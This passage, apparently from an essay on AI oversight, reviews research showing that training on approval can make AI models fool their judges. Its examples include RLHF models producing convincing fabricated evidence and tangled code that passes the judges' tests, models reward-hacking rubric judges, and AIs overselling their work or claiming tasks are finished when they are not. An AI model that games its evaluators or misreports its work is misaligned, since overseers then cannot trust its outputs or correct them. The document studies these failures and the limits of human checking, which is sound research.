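| Approved by the judge | 90 | 100 |
| Judge's catch rate | 50% | 0% |
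| Errors among approved outputs | 11% | 15% |

The AI has become more accurate, but the approved outputs now contain more errors. If an expert had been correcting the ten outputs that the judge rejected, final accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%. For approved outputs to become more reliable, training would have to turn at least eight out of nine of the errors the judge could see into right answers.

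The same thing can happen with automated judges. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training on rewards from automatic checks and finds that the average reward can rise while correctness falls, because the model produces more of the errors that the check accepts. The paper also reports that this happened in a language model, and that correcting for the check's errors reversed the trend.

People's preferences can reward errors too. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

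### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements of a model's outputs before and after RLHF. The model answered questions about long stories and wrote programs. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each and could see the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

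The researchers trained the story model in two ways, using a reward model based on either people's ratings of arguments about stories or general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly used simple tests.

| | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after | Rise in overall approval |
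|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | 41% | 65% | 6 points |
| Stories, general preferences | 47% | 70% | 9 points |
| Programs | 30% | 48% | 14 points |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so a drop in effort doesn't explain the result.

In these experiments, training made silent errors more common. Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent and included more convincing fabricated evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that often passed every test the students thought of. One of its programs passed all the student's tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

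When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correct answers, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. This method works only where someone can establish the right answers.

### Objections and later evidence

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found serious faults in this experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the software cut the stories so short that in about 87% of the examples the model being trained lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

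They retrained a newer model on the story task with general preferences, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining reward by giving up accuracy. They did not repeat the other two versions or the part with human judges. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The original researchers replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Many overseers do lack that time, but this doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when training can improve only an output's persuasiveness, but we can infer little from it about how often ordinary training has the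 same effect, because an AI that can find the right answer may gain more approval by giving it.

A later experiment kept the information intact and varied the quality of the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge marked each answer against a checklist, and a panel of three stronger models later marked the same answers.

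With a weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical points the model had newly gained early in training and 65% of those gained by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. A stronger judge reduced the problem a great deal but did not eliminate it, as the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The weak judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of all checklist points on the untrained model's medical answers, which would have looked tolerable to anyone deciding whether to use it. A judge's accuracy before a model is trained is thus a poor guide to its accuracy once training has fitted the model's outputs to the judge's weaknesses, so an organisation needs to measure it again after training.

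Even the stronger judge could reward only what was on the checklist. Judges that used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become less accurate and less concise. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes a model that could delay an urgent instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points by adding more advice. A layperson using the checklist might never notice the delay.

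A critic may help reduce the errors that matter most in training, which are wrong answers that the judge approves. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, such approvals made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 conditions reviewed, and debate often reduced them.

Developers can also train human judges on known mistakes. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed many more silent defects after seeing how their earlier programs had performed. The most useful examples would be the trained model's mistakes that judges had approved and experts later caught. But if developers retrain the model on the improved judges' approval, training may favour the errors those judges still miss, so experts have to keep supplying new examples.

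According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, current AI systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks and tasks that a program can't easily check. Training on approval would produce this pattern, though other causes could too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that AI systems could produce compelling but misleading safety research even without trying to sabotage it.

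### How people lose the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators of automated plants still have to take over when something unusual happens, but get less practice at running the plant. She also noted that operators at the time relied on skills they had learned before automation, and that their successors would not have those skills.

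A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, suggests that doctors can lose skill quickly once they start using AI. It compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it and the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28% to 22%. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in the doctors' patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Finding growths is also a different skill from checking an AI's findings, though the two are related.

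Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill to oversee it. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill an overseer needs most. Mitchell and colleagues also point to experienced developers who feel distant from the AI-written code they have to review.

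A non-expert has no professional skill to lose, but still depends on experts, who do. They choose the tests, write the planted errors and review what the overseer flags. In the first section's example, an infallible expert removed 30 errors at about $317 each. If the expert lost enough skill to miss a fifth of the flagged errors, the same process would remove 24 at about $396 each, and the overseer could not tell that anything had changed.

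Poor checking can also affect the AI. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers train new models on the approvals of people whose oversight has already deteriorated.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend working practices that preserve skill. A clinic could have its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI and track how many adenomas they find, which would give them practice and show whether their skill was declining. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making a judgement before seeing the AI's output may serve the same purpose, although this takes time and did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial.

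The design of the AI can also make a difference. In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Those who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-written hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.
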